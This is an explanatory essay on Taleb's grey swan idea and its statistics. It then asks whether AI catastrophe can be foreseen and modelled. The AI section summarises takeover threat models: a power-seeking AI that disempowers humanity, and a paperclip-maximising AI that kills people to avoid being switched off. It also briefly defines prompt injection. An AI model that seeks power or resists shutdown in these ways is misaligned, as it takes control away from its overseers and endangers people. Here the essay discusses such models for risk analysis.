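# Grey swans and AI catastrophe: Taleb's term and the argument that a foreseen danger is neglected

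## What Taleb meant by a grey swan

A grey swan is a rare event with very large effects that a suitable statistical model allows for, although nobody can give it precise odds. The trader and essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2007) described the idea in *The Black Swan*, which is mostly about black swans, extreme events that people neither expected nor could model. In popular usage, the term has since shifted towards dangers that people know about but fail to prepare for, and a few writers have applied it to catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Taleb's own meaning is statistical and rests on a distinction between quantities like body weight and quantities like wealth.

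In the book's third chapter, *The Speculator and the Prostitute*, Taleb asks the reader to imagine a thousand people in a stadium and then add the heaviest person imaginable. That person makes up well under one percent of the crowd's total weight. But if Bill Gates, whose fortune Taleb puts at about $80 billion, joins a thousand people who own a few million dollars between them, he holds nearly all of the group's wealth. A person would have to weigh fifty million pounds to make up a similar share of the stadium's weight. Taleb calls the world of body weights Mediocristan, which also includes height, calorie intake and mortality rates. He calls the world of fortunes Extremistan, which also includes book sales, city populations, earthquake damage and deaths in war. A quantity can also move from one to the other. In Taleb's view, war belonged to Mediocristan for as long as soldiers had to kill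 people one at a time, and moved to Extremistan when weapons of mass destruction arrived.

The two settings differ in what a person can learn from data. Someone who measures a hundred adults has a good estimate of average height, and one more adult will hardly change it. A sample of the same size can't reliably estimate average wealth, because the next person may own more than the first hundred combined.

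Black swans come from Extremistan, and Taleb says they have three features. The event lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards construct explanations that make it seem predictable. His examples include the First World War, the spread of the internet and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### How the definition developed

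The book's glossary has the shortest definition of a grey swan, under "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan". The entry covers black swans that people can take into account to some extent, such as earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes, but whose properties nobody can work out completely or calculate precisely. By this definition, a grey swan is still a kind of black swan. Each of the examples belongs to a large class of similar events with a long record, though the entry doesn't mention this.

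Taleb calls grey swans "Mandelbrotian" after Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician who coined the word "fractal" for rough shapes whose small parts resemble the whole. The coast of Britain, for example, looks much the same from an aeroplane as through a magnifying glass. Mandelbrot applied the same idea to numbers. In a fractal distribution of wealth, the super-rich compare with the rich roughly as the rich compare with the comfortable, and the pattern repeats at every higher level. Vilfredo Pareto, George Udny Yule and George Zipf had found parts of this earlier, but Taleb credits Mandelbrot with connecting them, linking randomness to geometry and taking the idea to its conclusion. Around 1960 Mandelbrot also presented the idea to economists and showed them that the bell curve did not fit prices. Taleb says they were excited at first, then saw that they would have to relearn their trade.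 He dedicated *The Black Swan* to Mandelbrot and titled its third part "Those Gray Swans of Extremistan".

Taleb distinguishes grey swans from black ones more sharply in Chapter 16, which is largely about Mandelbrot, than in the glossary. He calls grey swans "modelable extreme events" and black swans "unknown unknowns", and writes that Mandelbrot deals with the grey ones and he himself with the black. He compares this to economists' distinction between risk, which can be computed, and uncertainty, which cannot. He and Mandelbrot also looked for French words to express the difference, and settled on *hasard*, the tractable chance of dice, and *fortuit*, the accident nobody foresaw. Writers on risk still quote the chapter's wording. GARP's *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* is one example.

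The 2007 text of Taleb's *The Black Swan* supports reading a grey swan either as a kind of black swan or as its opposite. The second edition, from 2010, does not appear to take up the question. Its main addition is a postscript essay on robustness and fragility, whose opening headings concern other matters, such as what to learn from nature and how systems become fragile. The library catalogue of Round Rock, Texas, still lists Part Three under its old title. However, a footnote in the later edition's *Prologue* helps. In it, Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan", one that would be black to every observer, the worst mistake readers have made with his idea. The attacks of September 2001, for example, were a black swan to the victims but not to the perpetrators.

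Taleb (2020), in the technical monograph *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, extends this point to grey swans. They are now large deviations that are very rare and highly consequential but still consistent with the statistical properties of the process. Whether an event is a grey swan depends on the observer's model. An event that is grey to someone using a power law, the type of distribution described below, is black to a statistician who uses only the bell curve. The same crash can therefore be both, which resolves most of the puzzle.

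The monograph's example is the jump in the British pound when the result of the Brexit referendum surprised the markets. Taleb plots the currency's moves by size and frequency, and the jump falls about where a power law predicts. The model allowed for a move of that size, sooner or later, from some cause, which is all the foresight that the statistical sense of "grey swan" requires. It did not predict the vote, its date, or the direction of the pound's move.

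### The power law

The models in question have fat tails, which means that a few extreme events account for much of the total effect. A power law is the standard case. If X is the size of an event and x₀ is a threshold above which the law holds, then for any larger size x

P(X > x) = P(X > x₀) · (x/x₀)^(−a)

where P(X > x) is the probability that an event exceeds x, and a is the exponent. Doubling the size divides the frequency by 2^a, wherever one starts. With an exponent of 1, half as many people have more than two million dollars as have more than one million; with an exponent of 2, a quarter as many. The lower the exponent, the more room there is for extremes. (The monograph's general definition lets the formula drift a little at moderate sizes, provided it settles down far out in the tail.)

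In Taleb's example, 96 books a year sell more than 250,000 copies, and the exponent is 1.5. Sales of 500,000 are twice the threshold, so the number of books above that level is 96 divided by 2^1.5, or about 34. A million copies is four times the threshold, so the number is 96 divided by 4^1.5, which is 96/8 = 12. The 2007 text gives "around 8", which would require an exponent of about 1.8; perhaps the divisor was printed instead of the answer. The error doesn't affect the argument, since Taleb immediately adds that the real number might be as high as 20 or as low as 2.

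Small changes in the exponent have large effects. The last column of the table below comes from Taleb, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Exponent | Doubling the size divides the frequency by | A hundredfold size divides it by | Share of the total due to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 158 | 66% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000,000 | 4.6% |

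Taleb's own guesses for the exponent, which he labels vague approximations, include 0.8 for the intensity of wars, 1.1 for Americans' net worth, 2.8 for earthquakes, and 3 or lower for market moves. If the exponent is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of past cases never converges to a fixed value, however many cases there are.

A bell curve, by contrast, arises when an outcome adds up many small, independent steps of limited size, such as a dollar won or lost on each toss of a coin. Forty tosses have about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, and only one leaves the player forty dollars ahead. In nearly all the others, wins and losses mostly cancel, leaving the player close to even. If the steps depend on one another, so that winning makes further wins more likely, or if one step can be enormous, wins and losses can fail to cancel, and a power law may result.

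Statisticians measure distance from the middle of a bell curve in standard deviations, a unit of typical spread. The odds of landing more than 5 standard deviations above the average are about 1 in 3.5 million. At 10 standard deviations, they are about 1 in 10^23, according to Taleb's monograph. Doubling the size of the event makes it tens of thousands of trillions of times rarer, whereas under a power law with an exponent of 3 it would become only eight times rarer. Someone who has just witnessed a 10-standard-deviation event, or "ten sigma" event, therefore has much better reason to doubt the bell curve than to believe in a one-in-10^23 accident.

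The stock market crash of 1987 was a fall of more than twenty standard deviations. Taleb notes that if markets followed the bell curve, such a day would come once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. For anyone using a power law with a fractal exponent of 3, the crash is a grey swan, not an outlier. A fall of twenty units is then only 64 times rarer than a fall of five, so a price record covering many decades could well contain one.

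The same reasoning applies to events that have never happened. *The Da Vinci Code* sold around 60 million copies, and no ordinary book by a single author had sold 200 million. Taleb infers that such a book is still possible, and suggests that there might be one for every three successes on the scale of *The Da Vinci Code*. (This ratio is loose, since his earlier exponent of 1.5 would make it one in six.) He also argues that a war deadlier than the Second World War is unlikely but possible, even though it has no precedent. The grey swan is probably most useful as a disciplined way of allowing for events that are missing from the record, though it still requires a record of smaller events of the same kind.

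### Why the swan does not turn white

Although the formula is simple, Taleb denies that it turns extreme events into white swans, which in this chapter means predictable ones. Models of this sort leave the swans "gray, and only gray", because nobody observes the exponent. Analysts have to estimate it from data, and the events that would reveal it hardly ever occur.

Estimates of the exponent tend to be too high. Taleb says that if a process has a true exponent of 1.7, an analyst who sees only its data will probably compute something like 2.4, even with a million data points. He calls this the masquerade problem. A fractal process can take a very long time to produce its most extreme events, and until then it looks milder than it is. The monograph makes the same point about estimation in general, that the tail usually looks thinner in the data than it really is.

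Under the true exponent of 1.7, the formula implies that one in 100^1.7 events above the threshold, or about one in 2,500, is at least 100 times the threshold's size. Under the measured exponent of 2.4, it implies one in 100^2.4, or about one in 63,000, so the analyst has understated the frequency roughly 25-fold. The same mistake understates the frequency fivefold at ten times the threshold and about 126-fold at a thousand times, so the estimate is least accurate for the largest events, where the stakes are highest. Taleb lists an overestimated exponent among the causes of black swans, so this mistake can even undo the benefit of having the right kind of model.

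The crossover point above which the power law begins is also unknown. For books, it might be 200,000 copies or 400,000. The power law may stop at some upper limit, but nobody knows where, and an analyst who caps personal wealth at $150 billion can't justify that figure over $151 billion. The method is also circular, because the analyst needs data to find out which distribution applies, and needs to know the distribution to judge whether there are enough data. Assuming a bell curve from the start only hides this problem. Taleb and his colleagues worked with some 20 million pieces of financial data and never agreed on an exponent. They did agree that the distribution was fractal, and he reports that this was enough to make decisions.

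Neglect is not part of any of these definitions. A crash can be a grey swan in Taleb's sense even if every bank has modelled it and insured against it. If anything, the concept is closer to awareness of danger, since the chapter presents fractal models as a way to reduce surprise and compares their user to someone who is safer for knowing where the wild animals are. The book discusses neglect elsewhere. The *Glossary* defines "Black Swan blindness" as underestimating the role of black swans, and occasionally overestimating a particular one. Taleb also imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 11, 2001. The attack never happens, the airlines resent the cost, and the legislator retires believing he achieved nothing.

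## How grey swans differ from black swans, white swans and fat tails

Neglect entered the meaning of "grey swan" later, through writing on business risk. Leidner (2015), in *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks*, proposed software that searches news archives for the risks a company faces, and sorted those risks by how much they would surprise people if they happened. Obvious risks would surprise hardly anyone. Grey swans are hard to anticipate because they are unlikely, and nobody can anticipate black swans even in principle. Leidner credits both swan definitions to Taleb but leaves out the statistical model that made a swan grey in Taleb's 2007 book.

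By 2021 the definition had expanded to include the failure to prepare. *Respecting the Grey Swan*, a report by the risk and insurance firm Aon quoted by GARP, says that managers hear the warning, believe that the event is "unlikely to happen to us", and put their resources elsewhere. In the popular sense, a grey swan is a known, high-impact possibility that people judge unlikely and don't prepare for.

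An event can fit one sense without the other. Statisticians have modelled pandemics from the death tolls of past ones, and Singapore had learned from the SARS outbreak and won praise for its precautions early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020). So in Singapore a severe pandemic was something people could model and had prepared for. The discovery of intelligent life beyond the solar system is the reverse case. The research firm Macro Hive listed it among its grey swans for investors, while the MIT economist Andrew Lo uses it as an example of uncertainty that nobody can compute. (GARP's article includes both remarks, in separate passages.) Investors can neglect this possibility, but no model gives even rough odds for it.

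### White swans, grey rhinos and dragon kings

Taleb himself calls a visible danger that people ignore a "white swan". Saifutdinova's *Taleb warned of the threat of "white swans" instead of "black swans"* reports that, at an economic forum in Greenwich in October 2025, he advised investors to insure themselves against a stock market crash. His main example of a white swan was the US government's debt, which he had already described that way in January 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He warned that most people ignore such risks until it is too late. He said a black swan would now have to be a miracle that made the debt irrelevant. When asked whether AI could be that miracle, he said it might help and might also hurt, since the best jobs are now at risk. His quoted answer is about employment and doesn't mention catastrophe or grey swans.

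The timing of a white swan can be uncertain. Leidner quotes an older illustration of Taleb's, in which an observer in a helicopter sees heavy trucks heading for a bridge that can't bear them. The observer knows that the bridge will collapse, but not exactly when. The economist Nouriel Roubini called financial crises white swans in a 2010 book. In *The White Swans of 2020*, he compares crises to hurricanes, because they result predictably from weaknesses that have built up in the economy and from policy mistakes.

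In her 2016 book *The Gray Rhino*, the strategist Michele Wucker uses the term for a probable and obvious danger that people ignore. In a blog post on the Texas deep freeze of 2021, which GARP quotes, she complained that she had lost count of the crises that people called black swans despite plentiful warnings. A danger counts as a grey rhino only if people ignore it, which isn't true of a white swan. People also ignore grey swans in the popular sense, but because they think them unlikely, which they can't reasonably think of a grey rhino.

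The physicist Didier Sornette's term "dragon king" defines an event by its cause more than by anyone's awareness of it. Under a power law, the same process produces events of every size, so the largest ones have no warning signs of their own. A dragon king is larger than expected under the power law because an additional mechanism, such as a feedback loop or a tipping point, produced it. For example, firefighters who put out every small forest fire let dead wood build up until a fire starts that nobody can control. Dragon kings are partly predictable because people who monitor the system may notice signs of the coming change, such as slower recovery from small disturbances. A grey swan in the statistical sense offers no such signs, but it fits the same distribution as the smaller events.

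### Why a fat tail has no colour

In the monograph, Taleb attributes black swans to incomplete knowledge and says that fat tails only make them worse, because the surprises can be much larger. Roubini instead describes Taleb's black swans as events that emerge unpredictably from a fat-tailed distribution, a view Taleb rejects.

A fat tail is a property of a distribution and doesn't depend on the observer, whereas whether an event is a black, grey or white swan depends on what the observer knows. Taleb's standard example is a turkey that people feed every day until they slaughter it. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but a white swan for the butcher. Fat tails don't explain this difference, because the event is the same for both and only the butcher knows it is coming.

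The same holds when observers differ only in their choice of model. In March 2020, claims for unemployment benefits jumped by many standard deviations as the pandemic closed businesses. Taleb plotted the claims by size and frequency and found that the new figure hardly changed the exponent of the power law they already followed. The jump was therefore a black swan only to economists who relied on a bell curve.

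An event can therefore move from one swan category to another when an observer learns more about it, even though the danger itself hasn't changed. So the term "grey swan" is an incomplete description unless the writer says whose knowledge it refers to.

### A formal test

De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Unexpected*, tried to replace this judgement with a measurement. They call it Blackness, and define it for a new event of size S as

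β = (S − S₁) / (s_M − S₁)

where S₁ is the largest event so far and s_M is the upper limit that the past data suggest. An event with β below 0 is a white swan, since it is smaller than the record. Between 0 and 1 it is grey: it breaks the record but stays within the estimated limit. Above 1 it exceeds the limit as well, and is black. If the record is 100 and the estimated limit 150, an event of 90 is white, one of 130 is grey (β = 0.6), and one of 200 is black (β = 2).

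The difficult part is the limit. De Marzo and colleagues rank past events from largest to smallest and plot size against rank on logarithmic axes. A pure power law gives a straight line. If the distribution has a ceiling and the data are plentiful, the largest events bunch together beneath the line, because they have nowhere further to go. A number Q measures the bunching, and the estimated limit is

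s_M = S₁ · ((Q + 1)/Q)^γ

where γ is 1 divided by the exponent of the power law. With an exponent of 1, a Q of 10 puts the limit only a tenth above the record, while a Q of 0.1 puts it at eleven times the record. As Q approaches zero, the estimated limit goes to infinity.

Four of the ten events tested qualified as black swans: the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 in 1974, the First World War, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and footballer Lionel Messi's 455 league goals. The other six were grey swans, including the Second World War, the 1987 stock market crash, China's economic growth and the height of the Burj Khalifa, although the tower is about 70 percent taller than the previous record holder. The Second World War was less surprising than the First because the First had already shown how deadly a war could be.

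The air crash is the clearest example of the mechanism. Until the day before, past accidents suggested that a crash could kill at most about 200 people. Flight 981 killed 346. Airlines had recently introduced wide-body jets, which carry roughly twice as many passengers, so the possible death toll had risen while the accident data still reflected the older planes.

A power law that is stationary, meaning that its exponent and limits stay fixed over time, can't produce such a result. While the data are sparse, nobody can estimate the upper limit, or ceiling, so an event far above the record doesn't contradict any expectation. Once the data are plentiful, the record lies close to the ceiling, and nothing much larger can occur. Every record-breaking event is therefore grey. De Marzo and colleagues checked this with a simulation. They drew 100 numbers from a fixed power law and then 100,000 more,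 re-estimated the ceiling each time a new record appeared, and repeated this a thousand times. The frequency of black results went to zero. By this test, a black swan can occur only if the ceiling jumps.

Taleb would not accept the exercise, because he objects to the idea of an "objective" black swan. The test partly avoids that objection because it assumes an observer who knows only the sizes of past events. Its inventors accept that an analyst who also studied a system's surroundings could sometimes foresee a jump. For example, anyone who had counted the seats on a wide-body jet could have worked out that a crash might kill more than 300 people. Flight 981 was therefore a black swan to someone who knew only past casualty figures, but perhaps not to an aircraft engineer. The test also ignores consequences, so it groups a footballer's goals with a world war.

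### The 1987 crash, September 11 and COVID-19

Three well-known events show how much the labels depend on the definition behind them.

| Event | Taleb | Aon | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | Grey to a user of power laws | Not classified | Grey |
| September 11 | Black to the victims, not to the attackers | Grey | Black |
| COVID-19 | White | Grey | Not black; white by their cut-offs |

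The crash of 1987 is the easiest case to classify. The Dow Jones index lost about 23 percent in a day, its worst one-day fall, and both statistical approaches classify the crash as a grey swan. But in the formal test, De Marzo and colleagues find so little bunching among the largest daily market moves that the estimated ceiling is infinite, and they conclude that no move, however large, could be more than a grey swan. An index can't lose more than 100 percent of its value, so for falls at least, the infinite ceiling must come from having too little data.

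The sources disagree about whether the September 11 attacks were a grey or a black swan. Aon calls them grey because the threat of large-scale terrorism by al-Qaeda was well known. Taleb calls them black. The formal test also classifies them as black when it is applied to deaths, though De Marzo and colleagues admit that they can't find a clear reason for the jump in the ceiling. Part of the dispute is about how to describe the event. Officials expected a large attack by al-Qaeda, but the people in the towers had no reason to expect that hijacked airliners would destroy the World Trade Center. A writer who wants to call a disaster foreseeable can always describe it more generally, which makes it easier to claim afterwards that somebody saw it coming.

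COVID-19 has been called both a grey swan and a white one, though there is little dispute about the facts. Infectious disease had been on the World Economic Forum's lists of global risks since 2006, and in 2019 the World Health Organization warned that the world was not prepared. Taleb had written in 2007 of the risk of "a very strange acute virus spreading throughout the planet", as Mothership recalls. Aon calls the pandemic a grey swan because people knew of the danger but thought it unlikely. Taleb calls it a white swan because they should have expected it, and says that companies and governments had no excuse for being unprepared. In The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, he complained that governments "did not want to spend pennies in January" and that "black swan" had become "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us".

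The formal test also classes COVID-19 as a white swan, but because it killed far fewer people than the Black Death, not because of warnings or preparation. To count as black, a pandemic would have to kill more than 5 billion people, about 42 times the worst so far, so a disease could kill half of humanity without being a black swan. (The paper puts the Black Death at 200 million deaths, but its threshold implies about 137 million.) The threshold is so high because only a few dozen pandemics are on record.

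### Storms missing from the record

The formal test needs a list of past events of the same kind. Lin and Emanuel (2015), in *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, estimated the risk of storms in places with no such list. They define a grey swan cyclone as a high-impact storm that history would not predict but that may be foreseeable by combining historical data with physical knowledge. One of their cases is Dubai, on the Persian Gulf, where nobody has observed a tropical cyclone.

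Lin and Emanuel started from data on large-scale atmospheric and ocean conditions between 1980 and 2010. A computer model scattered weak disturbances evenly over the ocean, moved them with the winds, and used storm physics to calculate which ones would grow, given the sea temperature, the humidity and how the wind changed with height. They kept 3,100 simulated storms that came within 100 kilometres of Dubai with winds above 21 metres per second, and used a second model to calculate how far each would raise the sea at the coast. Finally, they fitted a long-tailed distribution to these surges to estimate how often each height would occur.

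The estimates give Dubai a surge of about 1.9 metres once in 1,000 years and about 4 metres once in 10,000. In the worst simulated case, a storm raised the sea by about 7.5 metres, with winds of 115 metres per second, compared with 87 in Typhoon Haiyan, the strongest ever observed in a tropical cyclone. The simulated storm is physically possible because the Gulf's water reaches 32 to 35 °C in summer and is too shallow for colder water to well up and weaken the storm. It is also extremely unlikely, as the most extreme surges have return periods between 30,000 and 200,000 years.

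People can therefore model an unprecedented event if they understand its mechanism well enough. Lin and Emanuel could rely on physics they had tested elsewhere. In Cairns, Australia, their simulated surges matched those of real storms fairly well. Their estimates for extreme surges there also fit the geological traces of ancient floods better than earlier estimates extrapolated from a few decades of records.

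The odds for Dubai are rough and can't be checked this way. The published error margins account only for the limited number of simulated storms, not for mistakes in the models, and Lin and Emanuel gave every storm the same average outer size because they knew too little about how size varies. The simulations also imply that a storm passes near Dubai about once every 27 years, but nobody has recorded one anywhere in the Gulf, so the model may produce too many.

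## Whether AI catastrophe can be foreseen and modelled

Like a cyclone at Dubai, an AI catastrophe has never been recorded. The term covers mass death, extinction or the permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems or by people who misuse them. The argument for treating it as a grey swan has three premises.

1. People have described AI catastrophe in advance.
2. It is modelable. Analysts can roughly estimate its likelihood and size, from past data or from knowledge of the mechanism.
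3. It is underweighted. People prepare for it less than its stated probability and size would justify.
4. It therefore deserves more preparation.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, though its parts are familiar from debates about AI risk. Most of the argument depends on premise 2. Disasters are easy to describe, but without an initial estimate of how likely one is, nobody can show that preparations fall short of what that likelihood justifies.

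### Uses of the term for AI

Few writers have applied "grey swan" to AI, and most of those who have weren't writing about catastrophe. Shackell's *Could a ‘grey swan’ event bring down the AI revolution?* (2025) uses the term in its popular sense and lists three kinds of shock that could abruptly halt the AI boom. Attackers could use cheap AI models to design toxins, drone swarms or cyberattacks. A court could rule that training AI on other people's text and images is commercial exploitation, exposing AI companies to enormous claims for damages. Or a free model could wipe out the profits of today's leading companies. Only the attacks could grow into an AI catastrophe, and Shackell doesn't discuss that outcome.

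The AI security company Gray Swan lists Zico Kolter as a co-founder in *Research-First AI Security*. According to The Indie Feed's *AI Security* (2026), Kolter defines a grey swan as "an unlikely event you can kind of see coming". He and his colleagues expect a widely reported breach through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. They consider such a breach highly probable, which would make it a white swan or a grey rhino.

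Taleb's warnings about AI have mostly been for investors. When shares in the chipmaker Nvidia plunged in January 2025, *Black Swan’s Taleb says Nvidia rout is hint of what’s coming* (Basak, 2025) reported that he expected worse for people who had bought AI stocks blindly. In February 2026 he warned that the rally depended on too few companies and that some software firms could go bankrupt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. Taleb does not appear to have called AI catastrophe a grey swan or given a view on human extinction through AI. He came closest when Walker asked him about self-improving AI in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*. He dismissed the idea of machines taking over the world, without using any of his swan terms for it.

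### Foreseeing the type and foreseeing the course

People have described AI catastrophe in advance. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the warnings to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might come to dominate humanity. The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good voiced similar fears between 1950 and 1966. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that people might give the first superintelligent machine goals that led it to destroy humanity.

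These writers foresaw a type of event that could unfold in different ways, and Kasirzadeh distinguishes two main possibilities. In the decisive version, an AI system far more capable than people causes an abrupt disaster. The usual reasoning is that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people to stop them turning it off, or to use their bodies as raw material.

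In the accumulative version, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken markets, governments and public trust, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

Someone watching for a decisive catastrophe would look at what the most advanced AI systems can do, while someone watching for an accumulative one would look at how well institutions recover from trouble, so each could easily miss what the other is watching for. If the final shock in an accumulative catastrophe were as ordinary as a bank failure, people might not agree even afterwards that AI was to blame. Like Sornette's dragon kings, an accumulative catastrophe could produce warning signs, because it involves feedback loops and thresholds. But Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say where the thresholds lie, so the signs would be hard to recognise.

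Premise 1 is therefore true of the type of event but much weaker for how the event would unfold. The September 11 attacks raised the same difficulty. General foresight may still justify general preparations, such as emergency plans and backup systems, but blocking a particular route to catastrophe requires knowing roughly what that route looks like.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect their chances of success, and outperform people at tasks that confer power. His estimates are now a historical example of how an analyst can put a number on something that has never happened.

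| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | First five raised by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 71.5% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 88% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 44% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 71.5% |
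| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 44% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. Raising each of the first five by a tenth of its value gives about 8 percent. (The sixth is left unchanged because it would exceed 100 percent.) Each change is too small for anyone to defend one figure over the other, but together they increase the result by more than half, because 1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61. Adding ten percentage points to each of the five instead gives 12 percent. Carlsmith's own estimate rose by about as much, to more than 10 percent, according to a note he added in 2022.

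Errors in the estimates for each step would partly cancel if they were independent, but someone who is too hopeful about one step may well be too hopeful about the others. Splitting a danger into steps can also make it look less likely than it is. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and ten steps at 90 percent each give a combined probability of only about 35 percent.

Lin and Emanuel had real storms to check against, but Carlsmith had no real cases with which to check his fifth step, so his percentages are judgements. He also considered only one route to catastrophe and left out deliberate misuse, so his 5 percent doesn't cover AI catastrophe as a whole. It is still a rough estimate based on a mechanism, which is all premise 2 requires. It doesn't make AI catastrophe a grey swan in the statistical sense, because it doesn't place the event on a distribution with smaller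 events of the same kind.

### Scenarios without a complete list

Carlsmith followed one story in detail, while *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for working with many. The method comes from terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive caesium to the north-east. No such attack has happened, but with this much detail an insurer can work out which customers would make claims and for roughly how much.

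Carpenter and colleagues want permanent teams to write scenarios like this for AI. Insurance analysts, working independently of the writers, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the whole process would repeat. The simplest version of the calculation comes from ordinary insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the cost of one of them. If catastrophes came once every 50 years on average and cost $100 billion each, for example, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year. The difficulty is in Z, because nobody can estimate the cost of an event without some idea of what the event is.

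Regulators assessing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, and are uncertain mainly about how often the drug will cause it. The economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues claim that advanced AI is harder still, because people can't complete the list. Some harmful events have already happened, others have only been imagined, and an unknown number have not occurred to anyone. Writing scenarios can identify some of the events in this last group, but never all of them.

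If they are right, nobody can calculate the total probability of AI catastrophe. But a sound estimate for a few scenarios would still set a minimum for the total, because the probabilities of scenarios that exclude each other add up, and any scenario that nobody has thought of can only increase the sum.

It is less clear whether the estimates would be sound. Insurers pricing imagined AI disasters would have no claims to correct their estimates, unlike the millions they have for car accidents. Carpenter and colleagues expect structured scenarios to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because analysts would have to give implausible stories a low weight. But people often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

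Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps routes to disaster without trying to quantify them. Chin objects that people usually discuss extinction from AI vaguely, without explaining how today's systems could lead to it. The paper covers six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of the steps between them. For weapons, the hazard is an AI model that can help someone make one, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A planner could use such a chart to decide where to intervene, but it doesn't indicate how much the intervention is worth. Chin's pathways therefore support premise 1, which was weak on whether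 the course of a catastrophe can be foreseen, more than premise 2.

### The case for calling it a black swan

Some writers regard AI catastrophe as a black swan, which would contradict premise 2. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses the term for large-scale harms that AI might do to society, and proposes principles to help regulators prepare for them. Since Kolt thinks regulators can anticipate these harms, the harms are closer to grey swans in the popular sense. *AGI as a black swan event*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the term to the creation of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), which it describes as potentially improbable, unpredictable and extremely consequential. But many people have predicted it for decades, so it could be a black swan only to someone who had ignored or rejected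 their predictions.

Jin and Lee (2025) make a more technical case in *Position* that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They build on *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, in which Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that such events can occur even in a stable world if people misjudge how likely or how harmful something is.

Jin and Lee compare the plan that is really best with the plan that looks best to an agent whose picture of the world is distorted. The agent can be an AI system or a whole community of researchers. The gap between the two plans is

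Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†)

where V is a plan's value in the real world, π\* is the best plan and π† is the one the agent chooses. A black swan occurs when the gap is large. Suppose that a plan looks worth 100 to the agent but is really worth 20, while the best plan looks worth 95 and is really worth 90. The agent chooses the first plan and ends up 70 worse off, even though the two looked almost equally good.

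According to Jin and Lee's theorems, a large gap can't arise if the world has only two possible states or the plan has only one step. With at least three states and two steps, at least one distorted picture of the world will produce a large gap. This proves that black swans are possible in any realistic setting, but not that they are inevitable, since an agent with an accurate picture would have no gap. The rest of their argument relies on how people judge risk. They point out that even AI researchers disagree about whether the extreme dangers are realistic.

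Jin and Lee's definition of a black swan is also unusually broad, because it includes events that people know about but consider less harmful than they are. They accept that many black swans become "merely rare events once partially understood". Much of what they describe would therefore count as a grey swan in the popular sense. They also recommend controlled stress tests, which would help little if nobody could learn about these dangers in advance.

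People who think AI catastrophe can be modelled can reply that the storms estimated for Dubai had no precedent there either. This reply only partly succeeds, because no theory of how advanced AI behaves is as reliable as the physics of storms. Still, researchers can test some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to their plans. That result applied to the models available at the time. Researchers would have to repeat such tests with every new generation of models, because the technology can change faster than the evidence about it, as happened with the wide-body jets that made Flight 981 so deadly.

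It seems that some routes to AI catastrophe can be modelled, very roughly, but the total risk cannot. A disaster that followed Carlsmith's six steps would not be a black swan to him. If it followed a route nobody had described, its course would surprise everyone, including the many people who had expected a disaster of that type.

### Precaution without odds

Someone who rejects even these rough estimates can still argue for preparation. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb and four co-authors, including the philosopher Rupert Read and the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam, argued that when an activity might cause ruin on a global scale and the odds are unknown, the people who want to go ahead must show that it is safe. In *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, Ferriss asked Taleb to explain the idea, and Taleb gave the example of an airline that isn't sure of its pilot's skills, whose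 passengers don't need to know the probability of a crash to stay off the plane.

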